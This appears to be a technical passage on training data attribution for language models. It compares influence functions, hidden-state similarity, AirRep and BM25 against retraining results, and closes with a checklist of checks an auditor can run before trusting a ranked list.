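Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures. One is that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost proportional to the identity matrix, so influence scores reduce to plain gradient dot products. Their results fit this, since LiSSA and the method without a Hessian usually had nearly the same accuracy. But in their theorem they attribute the reduction to the Hessian having curvature in only a few directions, which is not enough to cause it. Training gradients tend to lie in those directions, where the inverse can still change the scores greatly unless damping is heavy.

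Another explanation is that fine-tuning may not have converged. The accuracy of the gradient-based scores varied during training, while hidden-state similarity remained accurate.

An influence score depends on the direction of a parameter change as well as its size. The argument that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behaviour is therefore a weak objection to influence functions. It rests on an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters equally far, but only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests.

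Vitel and Chhabra reply that Li and colleagues used the default of averaging over all layers, and that a better choice of layers and aggregation can improve the scores. Their own experiments with mislabelled data support this.

The larger problem with the test is that it assumes examples of the same type are the most influential. Li and colleagues did some retraining to check this. On the emotion and grammar datasets, models trained on examples chosen by hidden-state similarity did better than those trained on examples chosen by gradients. This supports using similarity to select training data but does not show that similarity predicts the effect of removing an example.

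Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested prediction directly in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. They fine-tuned a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on 100 random subsets of each of four datasets and measured the LDS. Their own method, AirRep, trains a small text encoder to predict which of two subsets would give a lower loss on a test example. They produced the encoder's training data by fine-tuning the language model on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each. AirRep also gives more weight to the examples in a subset that are most relevant to the test example, instead of just adding up the scores.

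| Score | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, influence with compressed gradients | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Last-layer hidden states | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| General-purpose text encoder | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| AirRep | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

Hidden-state similarity matched types almost perfectly in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but it barely predicts the results of retraining here. The general-purpose encoder also matches types well but predicts retraining poorly, even within a single dataset. On SafeRLHF, which contains safe and unsafe responses, the encoder's top-ranked example had the same safety label as the test example 91 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for AirRep, but AirRep had a much higher LDS.

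AirRep's lead over LoGra comes almost entirely from Alpaca and SafeRLHF, as the two methods are nearly equal on FLAN and Tulu. Its main advantage is that, once trained, it needs about one-eightieth as much computation. Even if it must be trained from scratch, it uses less total computation than a small version of LoGra after about 475,000 examples. An encoder trained on results from the small model also worked well for models with up to 7 billion parameters.

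AirRep scores depend only on the text, so they would be the same for two networks trained with different seeds. They are suited to studying what networks tend to learn from a dataset, but not why one particular network gave an answer. Sun and colleagues tested AirRep only on fine-tuning.

Finding the documents that taught a model a particular fact is harder than finding documents of the same type. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, hidden-state similarity did poorly in every setting. The test questions were worded differently from the training documents, and the documents were all much alike in kind. With standard gradients, TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10 percent when 50 did. EK-FAC's share fell from 70 to 45 percent over the same change. BM25 did well throughout because the invented facts used distinctive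 words. Pretraining data often states a fact many times, so an auditor should expect the harder case, in which many documents teach the same fact.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining text. They trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that contained a particular construction or supported a particular fact, then kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the other got wrong. With the best method for each target, the proportion of the top ten sentences that contained the target ranged from 30 percent for reflexive pronouns, which BM25 found every time, to 86 percent for phrases such as "there are few". For facts, it was at most 35 percent.

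A ranking can be right even if few of the top sentences state the relevant fact or contain the relevant construction. Removing the sentences that supported a fact lowered accuracy on Wikipedia facts by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 percent, so the model must have learned many of these facts from other text. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, sentences with the relevant construction made up at most 34 percent of the 60,000 most influential, but the deletion test showed that many of the others mattered too.

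Sindlinger and colleagues also found that the wording of the question affects the result. For reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore", they had to rank sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect version. When there is a clear alternative answer, an auditor should likewise ask why the model gave its answer instead of that one.

The choice of method can greatly change the answer. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text encoders or shared words. Rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with those from text encoders, and this pattern broadly held across models.

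Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Chance accuracy is 50 percent, and accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when the two methods used the same kind of information. They therefore advise against substituting a low-compute text-similarity method for a gradient-based one.

High accuracy on this test does not make two methods interchangeable. Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate prediction rule for each test case, and the rule could reverse the scores, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would get 100 percent. This may explain why gradient similarity and influence functions predicted each other well although their average rank correlation was almost zero, since positive and negative correlations could cancel out.

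The study involved no retraining, so its results cannot show which method is right. An auditor looking for text of the same kind as an output can start with hidden-state similarity, or with BM25 when the output contains distinctive words. An auditor who wants to claim that the text caused the behaviour needs both a deletion test and either a gradient-based method or AirRep.

### Checks to run before relying on a list

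These checks run from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. **Do the representer values add up to the original network's logit?** With softmax, subtract the average of the original logits across classes first, because the refitted logits always sum to zero. If the values add up to the refitted logit but not the original one, the refit has changed the model, and a smaller λ may help. If they do not match the refitted logit either, the optimiser probably stopped too early or the last layer has an unpenalised bias.

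2. **Are the influence scores non-zero?** Count the test cases for which every score is zero, and look at the largest absolute score for each of the rest. If many are zero or around 10⁻³⁰, measure influence on the margin instead of the loss.

3. **Does the top of the list survive a change of settings?** Make λ or the damping ten times smaller and ten times larger, and count how many of the top ten examples remain. Two random top-ten lists from 50,000 examples would share 0.002 examples on average, so an overlap of three is not a coincidence, but the other seven examples depend on the setting. If the list will guide the training of a new network, repeat the check with another seed.

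4. **Does deleting the list beat deleting random examples?** Choose random examples with the same labels and similar lengths, and use the same initial weights and data order for both retrained networks. Repeat this with at least five seeds. If the list made no difference, it would still do more damage in all five pairs about once in 32 tries. Then delete the list for an unrelated test case, which should have much less effect on the prediction.
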